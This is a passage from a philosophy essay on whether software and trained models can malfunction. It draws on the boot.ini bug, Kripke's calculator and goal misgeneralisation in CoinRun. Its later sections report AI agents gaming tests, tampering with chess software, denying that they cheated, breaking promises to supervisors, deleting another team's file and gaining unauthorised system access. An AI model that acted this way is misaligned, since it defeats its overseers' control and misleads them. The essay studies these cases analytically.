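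4. So, on working hardware, no copy performs worse than the others or has side effects that the others lack.
5. If one copy does behave worse, the fault is in the hardware.
6. If all the copies behave badly, the fault is in the design, and there is no normal copy to compare them with.
7. Hence no copy of a program malfunctions.

Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers but types a plus sign, so the program returns 7 when given 3 and 4. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy against addition, because that is what the code specifies. By that standard every copy works correctly, and the mistake is the programmer's. A bug in the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can also spoil a correct program. Floridi and colleagues treat the compiler in this case as another piece of software with a design error.

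They do allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. If every copy of Microsoft Word restarted whenever someone switched from a left-to-right language to a right-to-left one and indented the text, while a rival word processor handled the same steps correctly, Word would misfunction by comparison. But this too is a design error. The same is true of the skin classifier with swapped colour channels, since after the update the clinic has a sound copy of a badly written version.

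The argument depends mostly on step 3, which says that the program determines the function. If we read a copy's function off its code, the copy cannot fail to perform it. Floridi and colleagues do not treat pens this way. A pen of the bad model still has the function of writing, not of writing poorly. If we took the faulty program's function from the programmer's intention, every copy would fail to perform its function of multiplying.

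Some philosophers define malfunction in terms of intended function. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, quote a definition by Baker on which a thing malfunctions if it fails to perform an intended function, even though performing it is physically possible and a competent operator is using the thing under the conditions it was designed for. On this definition every copy of the faulty program malfunctions, and so does every pen that writes too poorly to do its job. The disagreement is therefore less about software than about whether to count design errors as malfunctions. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because replacing a bad copy with another fixes only the faults that the copies don't share.

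The claim in step 5 that any difference between copies comes from the hardware is also open to question. Suppose that a download corrupts part of the file that holds the skin classifier's parameters, and the clinic later moves the file to a new server. This copy still gives worse scores than the others, although the server has no faults and the design is sound. Floridi and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a scratched CD-ROM corrupts an instruction, and lean towards blaming the hardware.

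They could say that a hardware fault must have damaged the file. That may be so, but a heart with a torn valve is broken even if the cause lies outside the heart. They could also say that the damaged file is no longer a copy of the program. This repeats Davies's argument about defective hearts and can be answered the same way, since the file descends from sound copies and still closely resembles them. So it seems that a copy of a program can malfunction in at least this way. Engineers guard against it by comparing checksums, short numbers calculated from a file's contents that almost always change if the contents do.

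### The upgrade that deleted boot.ini

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object on other grounds, saying that the argument rests on two presuppositions. One is *complete control*, the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The other is *self-containedness*, the idea that software is a unit that carries everything needed to determine that behaviour. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people's work comes between writing a program and running it. They argue that software can therefore perform badly without any hardware failure or design error.

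Basman (2016) describes how software "rots", as programmers call it, when the world around it gradually stops matching the assumptions built into it. An old program may fail to install or run on a new computer even though not one byte of it has changed.

Both sides discuss a bug in the online game EVE Online. On 5 December 2007 its maker, CCP, released a graphics upgrade that deleted boot.ini, a file Windows used to start up. Thorsteinsson (2007) gave the company's explanation in *About the boot.ini issue*. Since 2001 the game had included its own file called boot.ini, which the upgrade was supposed to replace. The installation script set the game's folder as the working folder and then gave the command to delete "boot.ini". The developers assumed this would delete the file in the game's folder, but in their scripting language the setting applied to commands that add files, not to the command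 that deletes them. Because the script didn't give a full path, the command deleted Windows's boot.ini, which was in the top folder of the drive. The language's documentation said that programmers *should* give the full path, when they had to.

The same upgrade did no visible harm on many computers. Windows could recover if it was on the first partition of the drive it started from. Most of CCP's own machines were set up this way, so the company's tests did not reveal the problem. Thorsteinsson installed the upgrade on the evening of the release, restarted the computer and noticed nothing wrong. EVE Online's notice to players, *Issue with the Upgrade from Classic to Premium*, said the problem affected Windows XP and older versions but not Vista or Macs.

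Floridi and colleagues classify the bug as a design error. Every copy of the upgrade had the bug, so there was no normal copy for comparison. According to Buda and colleagues, De Haas and Houkes place some of the responsibility on the engineers of Windows, which let an installer delete such a file. Buda and colleagues object that this only moves the blame from some software engineers to others. Thorsteinsson had also wondered why Windows did not protect the file, but he declined to blame Microsoft for CCP's mistake.

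The facts count against self-containedness. Identical copies of the upgrade disabled one healthy computer and left another working, and nobody could have predicted which from the script alone. But this isn't an example of a malfunctioning copy, because any other copy would have done the same thing on the same computer. The failure also involved a design error, the missing path, and CCP corrected the script the next morning. Basman's rotting program is a better example of failure without a design error, because it may have been faultless for the computers that existed when it was written.

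De Haas and Houkes's reply therefore narrows the argument without defeating it. A sound program can fail outside the conditions it was made for, much as a healthy heart fails without oxygen, so hardware faults and design errors are not the only causes of failure. But intact copies of the same program still behave alike in the same conditions. The point about complete control matters more for blame than for malfunction. A fault that no available technique could have found is still a fault in the design, though it may be unfair to blame the designer for it. De Haas and Houkes would probably not separate the two so neatly. In a short summary of their paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), they say that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

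### Why behaviour alone cannot show a breakdown

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke gave a reason to doubt that a complete record of a machine's behaviour would settle whether it is broken. He invented an operation called quaddition, which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below some limit, and otherwise gives 5. If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below the limit, everything it has done so far fits both operations.

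Now someone enters two larger numbers and the calculator displays 5. Whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer stipulated, so we cannot tell from its physical behaviour. If the calculator was running a program for quaddition, 5 is the correct output and the machine is working properly. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, considers the natural response that the calculator is an adding machine that has malfunctioned. Kripke's answer is that this assumes it was running a program for addition.

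Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes a circle in working out which function a machine computes. Real machines break down, so we have to idealise the machine's behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns. But we can't tell which outputs result from breakdowns until we know which function the machine computes.

With a calculator, we can escape the circle by asking the designer, but this helps less with a trained model. The developers of a skin classifier can say that it is meant to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, which makes "benign" the wrong answer for a melanoma. But nobody specified how the classifier should turn 268,203 input numbers into a score. We can therefore tell from the developers' intention that the output is wrong, but not whether the model malfunctioned.

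*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) distinguishes what a machine computes from what it should compute. On this account, the machine's internal structure alone determines what it computes, but what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or the machine's role in a larger system. A machine miscomputes when it computes one function and should have computed another.

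Tucker imagines three devices of the same kind, which should all give a low voltage in response to a certain input. The first does. The second is damaged and gives 9 volts, so it miscomputes. The third is so badly damaged that it gives no output. Tucker says it does not miscompute, because it is not computing, just as a diagram cannot misrepresent anything unless it represents something. A machine that is undamaged but wrongly designed can also miscompute. On this account, the program with the plus sign miscomputes whenever it adds two numbers whose sum differs from their product.

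Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that machines never miscompute. An AND gate, for example, is a circuit that gives a high output only if both its inputs are high. It might work by adding the two input voltages and checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If each input is either 0 or 5 volts and the threshold is 7, both must be high. If wear lowers the threshold to 3, one high input is enough, and the gate now computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate may have malfunctioned as a physical component, but argues that it has not miscomputed, because computing means following the rule embodied in a machine's physical structure, and the gate follows its new rule perfectly. On this view, every supposed miscomputation is either a hardware problem or somebody's error in designing, making, programming or using the machine.

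Dewhurst and Tucker hardly disagree about the facts, since both can say that the gate has changed, that it now computes OR and that its designer wanted AND. Dewhurst's way of speaking usefully makes people say where the fault lies, since a worn component and a programming error need different remedies. Its disadvantage is that it infers the machine's rule from whatever the machine currently does, and we can never use such a rule to show that the machine needs repair. We need a standard from outside the machine for that, and Dewhurst brings one in by calling the gate a malfunctioning component.

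Computing correctly is also different from getting the right answer. The Brains Blog's *The Importance of Miscomputation* points out that a system can compute perfectly while working with false representations, and can miscompute and arrive at a true one. A classifier that does every multiplication correctly and still gives the wrong label is an example of the first case.

### Errors in a system that learned its behaviour

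Buda and colleagues extend this debate to machine learning by dividing a system into three components. The *training sample* is the set of examples. The *training engine* is the program that adjusts the parameters, and it has a specification like any other program. The *learned model* is what the engine produces. The model has no functional specification of its own, so it has no standard of correctness like the one addition provides for the program with the plus sign, unless we let the model's own behaviour define its function, in which case it could never be wrong.

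They distinguish three kinds of error:

- An *error of design* is a flaw in the sample or the engine. It may be an inconsistency, such as a training objective that does not suit the final step of the network's calculation. It may also be an omission, such as a missing setting or incomplete data.
- An *error of prediction* is any mismatch between the model's label and the true one.
- An *error of justification* occurs when a model relies on a pattern that it should not rely on, even if its answer is right.

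Dividing the system in this way affects the argument that copies never malfunction, which requires all the tokens of a type to be the same. Copies of a finished model meet that requirement, but models from separate runs of the same engine on the same sample do not, because training usually starts from random parameters. Buda and colleagues mention the "Rashomon effect", in which models that do equally well on a test give contradictory predictions for individual cases. Sometimes one run also produces a model that is worse overall. If we treat the sample and engine as the type and each trained model as a token, the worse model dysfunctions because it is less reliable than one justifiably expects, like the starter motor with missing teeth. This is so even though the hardware worked and the same design usually gives good results. Floridi and colleagues could answer that each run creates a new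 type, but nothing seems to require us to count them that way, and a developer who throws away the bad model and trains again is treating it as a defective token.

#### The wolf in the snow

Buda and colleagues illustrate errors of justification with a program that classified pictures as wolves or dogs. In its training pictures, the wolves often stood in snow. Researchers examined the program with LIME, a technique that hides patches of a picture to estimate which of them affect the model's answer, and found that it was relying on the background. The inventors of LIME had chosen the pictures by hand to produce this flaw, because they wanted to see whether people would notice it, although Buda and colleagues present the snow as an accident of the data. The program was therefore a success by the experimenters' standard, and it counts as defective only if we suppose that somebody wanted to identify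 wolves.

If we do suppose that, the program's habit involves all three kinds of error. The sample lacked dogs in snow and wolves on grass, which is an error of design. When the program calls a dog in the snow a wolf, it makes an error of prediction. When it calls a wolf in the snow a wolf, it makes an error of justification. One picture can involve all three because the first is a cause, the second is an outcome and the third is a way of reaching an outcome.

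The table compares this program with a second, imaginary classifier whose developers trained it on both animals against many backgrounds.

| Case | Error of design? | Error of prediction? | Error of justification? | Is the model damaged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow classifier calls a wolf in snow "wolf" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Snow classifier calls a dog in snow "wolf" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
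| Second classifier mislabels an animal hidden by fog | No | Yes | No | No |
| Copy of the second classifier with corrupted parameters mislabels a clear picture | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Three of the four cases involve a prediction error, and each needs a different response. The snow classifier needs new training pictures, the corrupted copy needs replacing, and the only option in the fog may be to take another photograph. Buda and colleagues' scheme works well for tracing errors back to the sample or the engine, but it has no separate category for damage to a finished model. Such damage would have to go under the older category of operational malfunctions, meaning failures caused by hardware.

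The snow classifier itself does not dysfunction, since every copy relies on snow and none is worse than the rest. It resembles the gosling that imprinted on a porcupine. The training engine picked up the most useful pattern in the sample, as it should have, and the resulting model is sound but relies on the wrong feature.

#### Is every wrong prediction a miscomputation?

Buda and colleagues include errors of prediction in their taxonomy of miscomputations. They consider such errors inevitable, partly because a model only approximates the pattern it is meant to learn and partly because the input may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Tucker regards miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction. If both the taxonomy and Tucker's definition are accepted, even the best possible classifier malfunctions whenever it misclassifies a picture because of fog. Every error would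 then be a malfunction, so there would be no distinction between malfunction and error in normal operation.

Tucker assumes for simplicity that computation is non-probabilistic, and defines miscomputation by comparing the function a machine computes with the one it should compute. Under this definition, a classifier that computes exactly the function it should does not miscompute when it mislabels an ambiguous picture. The wrong label would count as a miscomputation if the standard for each calculation were the truth about each picture.

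In discussing users' evaluations and requirements, Buda and colleagues also suggest a less drastic test, which compares the distribution of a system's outputs with a reference distribution. The system miscomputes if the distance between the two exceeds some threshold. Suppose the second classifier is expected to mislabel 5 pictures in 100. If it mislabels 5, it may pass the test. If it mislabels 20, something is probably wrong, although the test cannot show which of the 20 errors a sound copy would also have made. This restores a distinction between ordinary errors and a system that has gone wrong, but it applies only to a batch of outputs, not to any single one.

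The test also needs a reference, and different references can give opposite verdicts. Buda and colleagues imagine a program that labels faces as male or female, trained only on men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. It then receives a picture of a man with feminine features. If it answers "female", its answer fits the training sample, but the sample does not match the world, and they count this as a miscomputation. If it answers "male", it is right about the man but departs from the pattern in the sample, and they say this can also be interpreted as a miscomputation. These verdicts are consistent because, as Tucker allows, a device can violate one set of norms while satisfying another. But either answer can then count as a miscomputation, so the developers cannot tell whether to repair the program until they decide which reference it has to match.

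## Which standard a trained model is held to

To judge whether a trained model is working, we need a standard, and there are at least four candidates: the training objective, the developer's intention, the job that a mechanism inside the model may have acquired in training, and the user's purpose. These can differ a great deal for a trained model, whereas they hardly differ for a can opener, since its maker and its buyer both want open cans and every part helps to open them.

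### Four verdicts on one melanoma

In the referral case, the skin classifier has learned to predict which patients doctors refer for biopsy. It labels the melanoma of the nurse's patient benign because doctors would not have referred that patient.

This output is right by the training objective. A score of 0.9 for this lesion would have alerted the nurse, but because patients whom doctors passed over count as benign in the training data, the training program would have penalised that score about twenty times as heavily as a score of 0.1.

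Judging the output by the developers' intention is less simple, because they had more than one. They meant to predict referrals, which the model does. Presumably they also meant to help clinics find cancer, and chose referrals as the target because the records were easy to get. People who talk about what the developers intended usually mean helping clinics find cancer, and by that standard the output is wrong.

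Suppose that a group of units in the network responds to uneven colour, and that training strengthened the group's influence on the score because doctors often refer unevenly coloured lesions. This melanoma is an even pink, so the units are working correctly when they don't respond. In a different photograph, glare might hide the uneven colour of a lesion that doctors had not referred. The units would then have failed to perform their function, but the output would still be right by the training objective.

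The output is wrong for the nurse, who wants to know whether the lesion is dangerous, but the same score is correct for an administrator who uses the program to forecast demand for biopsy appointments.

The nurse, the administrator and the developers in this example could agree about the lesion, the label, the parameters and the score, and still disagree about whether the classifier worked. It is fairly easy to find out what users and developers want, and the training objective is in the code. The standard based on the mechanism's function is the one that needs a defence, because nobody designed the group of units, and it isn't obvious that something nobody designed can have a function.

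### Whether training gives a model functions

Trained parameters look like good candidates for having functions on the historical account. The units that respond to uneven colour influence the score because doing so lowered the penalty during training, and that effect explains why the influence exists.

Fred Dretske made a similar argument about animals in 1988. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Something in the rat's brain already responds to the light. Learning gives this response control over the paw because the response occurs when the light is on. Dretske held that indicating the light then becomes the response's function. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory also lets functions come from learning, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend it for artificial systems. Shea accepts that a chance duplicate of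 a person would at first have no states with settled content, but holds that it would acquire some as it learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. A network gets an enormous amount of such feedback during training, though for many models the feedback stops when training ends.

Justin Garson's theory of function seems even better suited to trained models, because it doesn't require copying. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) holds that a trait's function is whatever it did to help its bearers reproduce more than others in the same population, or simply outlast them ("differential retention"). The restriction to populations rules out cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024)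 takes a population to be a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing, which rocks on a beach mostly don't do.

This restriction causes trouble for trained models. Most networks are trained by gradient descent, which works on a single set of parameters. At each step, it calculates which small change would lower the penalty and makes that change. It doesn't create variants, test them and discard the worst, so it looks more like a sculptor correcting a statue than like natural selection.

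One reply is that the population is inside the network. Let the score be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, each h is the strength of one unit's response to the image and each w is the weight that the network gives to that response. With the penalty −log(p) for a malignant image, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − p) × h.

While p is 0.1, the weight of every active unit grows in proportion to 0.9 times the unit's response. Once one unit has raised p to 0.99, that factor falls to 0.01 for every unit, so a unit that becomes useful early limits how much the others' weights can grow. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that don't help lower the penalty fade towards zero. The units therefore affect each other's chances of persisting. Still, a weight of 0.3 has neither survived nor been eliminated,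 and a network often spreads one mechanism over many units, so it is doubtful whether the units are individuals in Garson's sense.

Another reply is that developers select among models. They often train a model several times with different random starting values or settings, keep the version that does best on a test and delete the rest. These versions form a population with differential retention, and releasing the best one adds copying. But this selection can give a function only to the model as a whole, because nobody compares the internal mechanisms.

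The best reply, which does not depend on a population, is that Millikan's theory already gives functions to the products of devices that have functions, such as the pictures from a Polaroid camera. The training program is such a device, because its designers made it to produce models that score well on an objective. It does so by building mechanisms that lower the penalty, so those mechanisms have the derived function of doing what lowered it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* reports Garson's view that Millikan's theory cannot account for new traits, such as behaviour that an animal learns through reward. This supposed failure was a motive for the generalised theory. Even if Garson is right about animals, the mechanisms in trained models seem to have derived functions, because the training program has known designers and a known purpose.

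The lack of a population rules out one way of assigning functions to trained mechanisms. A trained mechanism can still have a function, but only one that helped with the training objective.

The standard a model is held to affects what researchers may say about its contents. In machine learning, a "representation" is any internal encoding of data that a model can use. Landau and Keren object to drawing larger conclusions from this usage, as in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. That hypothesis holds that different models converge on similar encodings because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence for convergence comes from comparing which inputs the models treat as alike. If a pattern of activity occurs for dogs and also for horses in poor light, such comparisons cannot show whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dogs or horses in poor light"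 and is always right. Landau and Keren argue that to tell which, one has to know what function the pattern serves and which later parts of the model use it.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's, in which content depends on the consumer, to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to stand for words. Mallory concludes that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The embedding of "melanoma" would then describe where the word appears in text, not the disease. Someone who used it as a source of medical facts would be holding it to a standard that its training never involved.

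Experiments can show what role a part plays. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network with four inputs in which one pair of units has equal values exactly when the first two inputs match. If an experimenter sets those units to the values they would have had for other inputs, the output changes just as it would in a simple circuit that checks for a match. The pair therefore carries that information for the rest of the network. But damage to the units would change their role, and the same experiment would then reveal the new role without showing that anything was wrong. As with Cummins's account of the heart, the norm has to come from somewhere else, and here it can come from training.

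### The coin at the end of the level

Even a complete record of a model's training may be consistent with more than one account of the model's function. A well-known example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game whose levels a program generates. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers placed it randomly where the agent could reach it. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end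 of the level.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. On the test levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin caused every reward the agent received, which suggests that the agent's function was to get the coin. But an agent that simply went right would have received the same rewards on every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem more generally. Two settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data yet behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the tendencies built into the model and on chance, including the random initial values.

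The frog that snaps at pellets presents the same difficulty. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, follows Neander in ordering the possible contents of the frog's signal as means to ends. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. Similarly, the agent moves right in order to reach the coin, and reaches the coin in order to get the reward. When someone moves the coin, the agent still performs its function perfectly if that function is to move right. If its function is to get the coin, it fails, but it is not necessarily malfunctioning, because one of its normal conditions, a coin at the right-hand end, no longer holds.

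Bergman thinks there is sometimes no fact about which of these contents a signal has. He compares this with vagueness, since "bald" is a useful word even though there may be no exact number of hairs that separates bald people from everyone else. His main argument is that philosophers disagree about what a correct theory should say about the frog, and that the best explanation for this is that the frog's signal has no single content. The argument is not conclusive, since people also disagree for a long time about questions that are merely hard. It is more persuasive for trained models, because developers can record every level, reward and adjustment in a training run, while nobody can recover the full history of frogs. If two functions fit the whole training record equally well, there is no missing history that could show which is right.

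What the agent tends to do is a separate question that experiments can settle. To test whether their agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going in all 114 cases. Its training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest for positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor moved away from the positions the critic rated most highly, and neither component was tracking the coin. The actor made a mistake at the wall by the critic's standard, but both components were wrong by the standard of the game's reward.

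### Losing an ability and misdirecting it

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a failure of capability generalisation, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it remains competent but pursues something other than the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of failure with a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, and in training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included those penalties. It would have received no penalties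 by standing still, which shows that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that has stopped working.

It is harder to draw the line exactly. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it was following some fixed rule d without any goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards

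p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules

Here η is the probability of each reward or rule before the path is observed. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and p_agent is, on average, the larger. In a small grid world, the formula gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a path that led to the goal's former location, and 6.74% to a path that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for large environments. Shah and colleagues instead ask whether a little further training would make the model achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If so, the model already had the capability. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire to reach it.

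The effect also occurs outside games. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. Every example included a question before the answer, so the examples fitted "ask for what you need" and "always ask something" equally well.

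The agent with the inverted view resembles the healthy heart without oxygen, since it will work again as soon as someone turns the picture the right way up. The CoinRun agent is closer to the gosling that imprinted on a porcupine, but the match is imperfect because the agent will collect the coin again if the coin goes back to the end of the level. The agent still has the wrong goal of running to the right, but an observer who sees it collect the coin might conclude that only the conditions were at fault.

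Changing the training can correct this kind of error. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents earn points for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were dead, but agents trained on 100-step games did not. The objective was the same for both groups and never rewarded shields, so the fault lay in the range of training situations rather than in what the developers chose to reward.

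In other cases the reward is at fault. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never completed the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The AI developer Anthropic uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter but not necessarily the spirit of a model's training. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by how well the agent scores on its training reward. The boat scores well, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin has moved.

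The table applies three of the four standards to these cases. The fourth, the user's purpose, matches the developer's intention in every case as long as the user wants melanomas found, races finished, coins collected and spheres visited in order.

| Case | Training objective | Developer's intention | What training shaped the mechanism to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on referrals calls a melanoma benign | Right | Wrong | Right |
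| Boat circles in the lagoon | Right | Wrong | Right |
| CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Wrong | Wrong | No settled answer |
| Sphere-visiting agent gets stuck when its view is inverted | Wrong | Wrong | Fails, but outside its normal conditions |

### Models that game their tests

Language models that work as agents now show the same behaviour on a larger scale. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play, and that the earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Ward comments, "Nothing malfunctioned." In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin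 (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

Such results do not by themselves show what goal a model has. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

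They applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training seems to have made the model more responsive to what it had learned about the grader's rewards. OpenAI did not release these versions, and the trend varied between tasks.

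The remedy that worked for CoinRun may not work here. Developers can move the coin because they know that reaching it is different from reaching the wall. If they add new situations to a language model's training, a grader scores those too, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's scores does as well as one that shares the developers' aims. The finding is also a problem for anyone who hopes that a model's proper function is what its developers want. In the ordering that Bergman describes, the model helps users in order to satisfy the grader, and the grader's approval shaped the parameters. Under a historical theory that favours the later items in this ordering, as Millikan's does for the frog, the model's function might well be to satisfy the grader.

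Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the range, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The measure covers more than fooling a scoring system. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

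This spread bears on whether cheating is a malfunction, because Floridi and colleagues count a harmful side effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. When every leading model cheated often, one could have compared cheating to the exhaust of a petrol car, an unavoidable side effect. Now that one model has a cheating rate of 0.8%, that comparison is much harder to defend for a model with a rate of 62.8%, provided that the model that cheats less is about as useful and readily available.

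### Whether misalignment is a malfunction

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. One can argue from the model's intended function that this is a malfunction. Baker defines malfunction as failure to perform an intended function that the thing could perform, and the boat fits this definition. It was in the game its developers had trained it for and could have finished the race, but it went round in circles. The chess case fits less well, because a model that cannot beat Stockfish fairly does not malfunction by losing. The complaint against o3 is that it did something harmful instead of losing.

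Ward's remark expresses the opposite view, and it is correct about the condition of the models. Nobody had damaged o3 or the boat's agent. Every copy of the CoinRun agent behaved the same way, and the agent kept the abilities it had acquired, as the definition of goal misgeneralisation requires. There was no broken part to replace, because restoring the original parameters would restore the original goal.

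Both views can be right because they apply different standards. The boat's agent did what its training objective rewarded, but not what its developers intended. The verdict also depends on which level one examines. The training program worked because it found parameters that scored well, and the model it produced worked by the standard of that score. The development project failed because it was supposed to deliver a boat that races.

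The level also matters when we compare models from separate training runs. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour whichever random starting values they used, so none of their agents was a defective product of the training method. If nine out of ten runs had produced agents that went for the coin, it would be reasonable to call the tenth agent a malfunctioning product, even though every copy of it behaved alike.

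Two sets of incidents in 2026 involved failures at several levels. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' cyber safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the tests, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions online after the testers had intentionally given it internet access. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In the first set, the test environment malfunctioned, since it was not configured as intended. But the misconfiguration cannot explain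 the models' part in those incidents, because a model behaved similarly in the UK test, where there was no misconfiguration.

It seems best to treat most misalignment as error in normal operation that results from a design error, and to keep "malfunction" for lost capacities and damaged parts. This is mainly because people who hear that something has malfunctioned expect a repair or a fresh copy to fix it, but neither would fix a model with the wrong goal. A model can still be both misaligned and broken, for example if corrupted parameters make one copy cheat when the sound version refuses to.

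### Whether the verdict is arbitrary

If the same output can be right by one standard and wrong by another, it may seem that anyone can get the verdict they want by choosing the standard. A company could answer every complaint by pointing to the training objective, and a critic could always find some purpose the model had failed to serve.

Part of this worry comes from confusing relative with arbitrary. A train that arrives at 10.15 may be on time by the revised timetable and late by the original. Both verdicts are matters of fact, and the train company's preference for the revised timetable doesn't change whether the train was late by the original. Likewise, it is a fact that the boat's agent scored well on its training objective, and also a fact that it did not finish the race. Biologists also use more than one notion of function. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, recommends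 recognising several within a single discipline, and this has not made it arbitrary whether a heart can pump.

The reason for asking whether a trained model is in error narrows the choice of standard. An engineer who wants to know whether a training run went wrong should compare the model with the training objective, since no run can be expected to achieve what its objective leaves out. A clinic deciding whether to use a skin classifier trained to predict referrals should compare it with the clinic's own purpose. If the maker sold the classifier as a melanoma detector, the maker cannot reasonably defend it by saying that it predicts referrals well. But a user's purpose carries little weight if nobody had reason to expect it, so someone who uses the classifier to grade leather has no grounds for calling it broken.

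The timing of the choice also matters. Developers who choose a standard only after seeing the output can always find one that the output meets, and then the model can never be wrong. Kripke's calculator raises the same problem, and the remedy is again a standard that the designer stipulated beforehand.

What training shaped a mechanism to do can still be indeterminate. If the training record fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, it doesn't settle whether the agent that runs past the coin is malfunctioning, and insisting on an answer would be arbitrary. The developers can still say which goal they meant, but they can test for it only on levels where the two goals lead to different places.

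## Errors that a sound model is expected to make

Even if developers state their standard beforehand, choose an objective that matches it, collect honest labels and train without problems, their model will still classify some melanomas as benign, partly for arithmetical reasons.

### Where the errors come from

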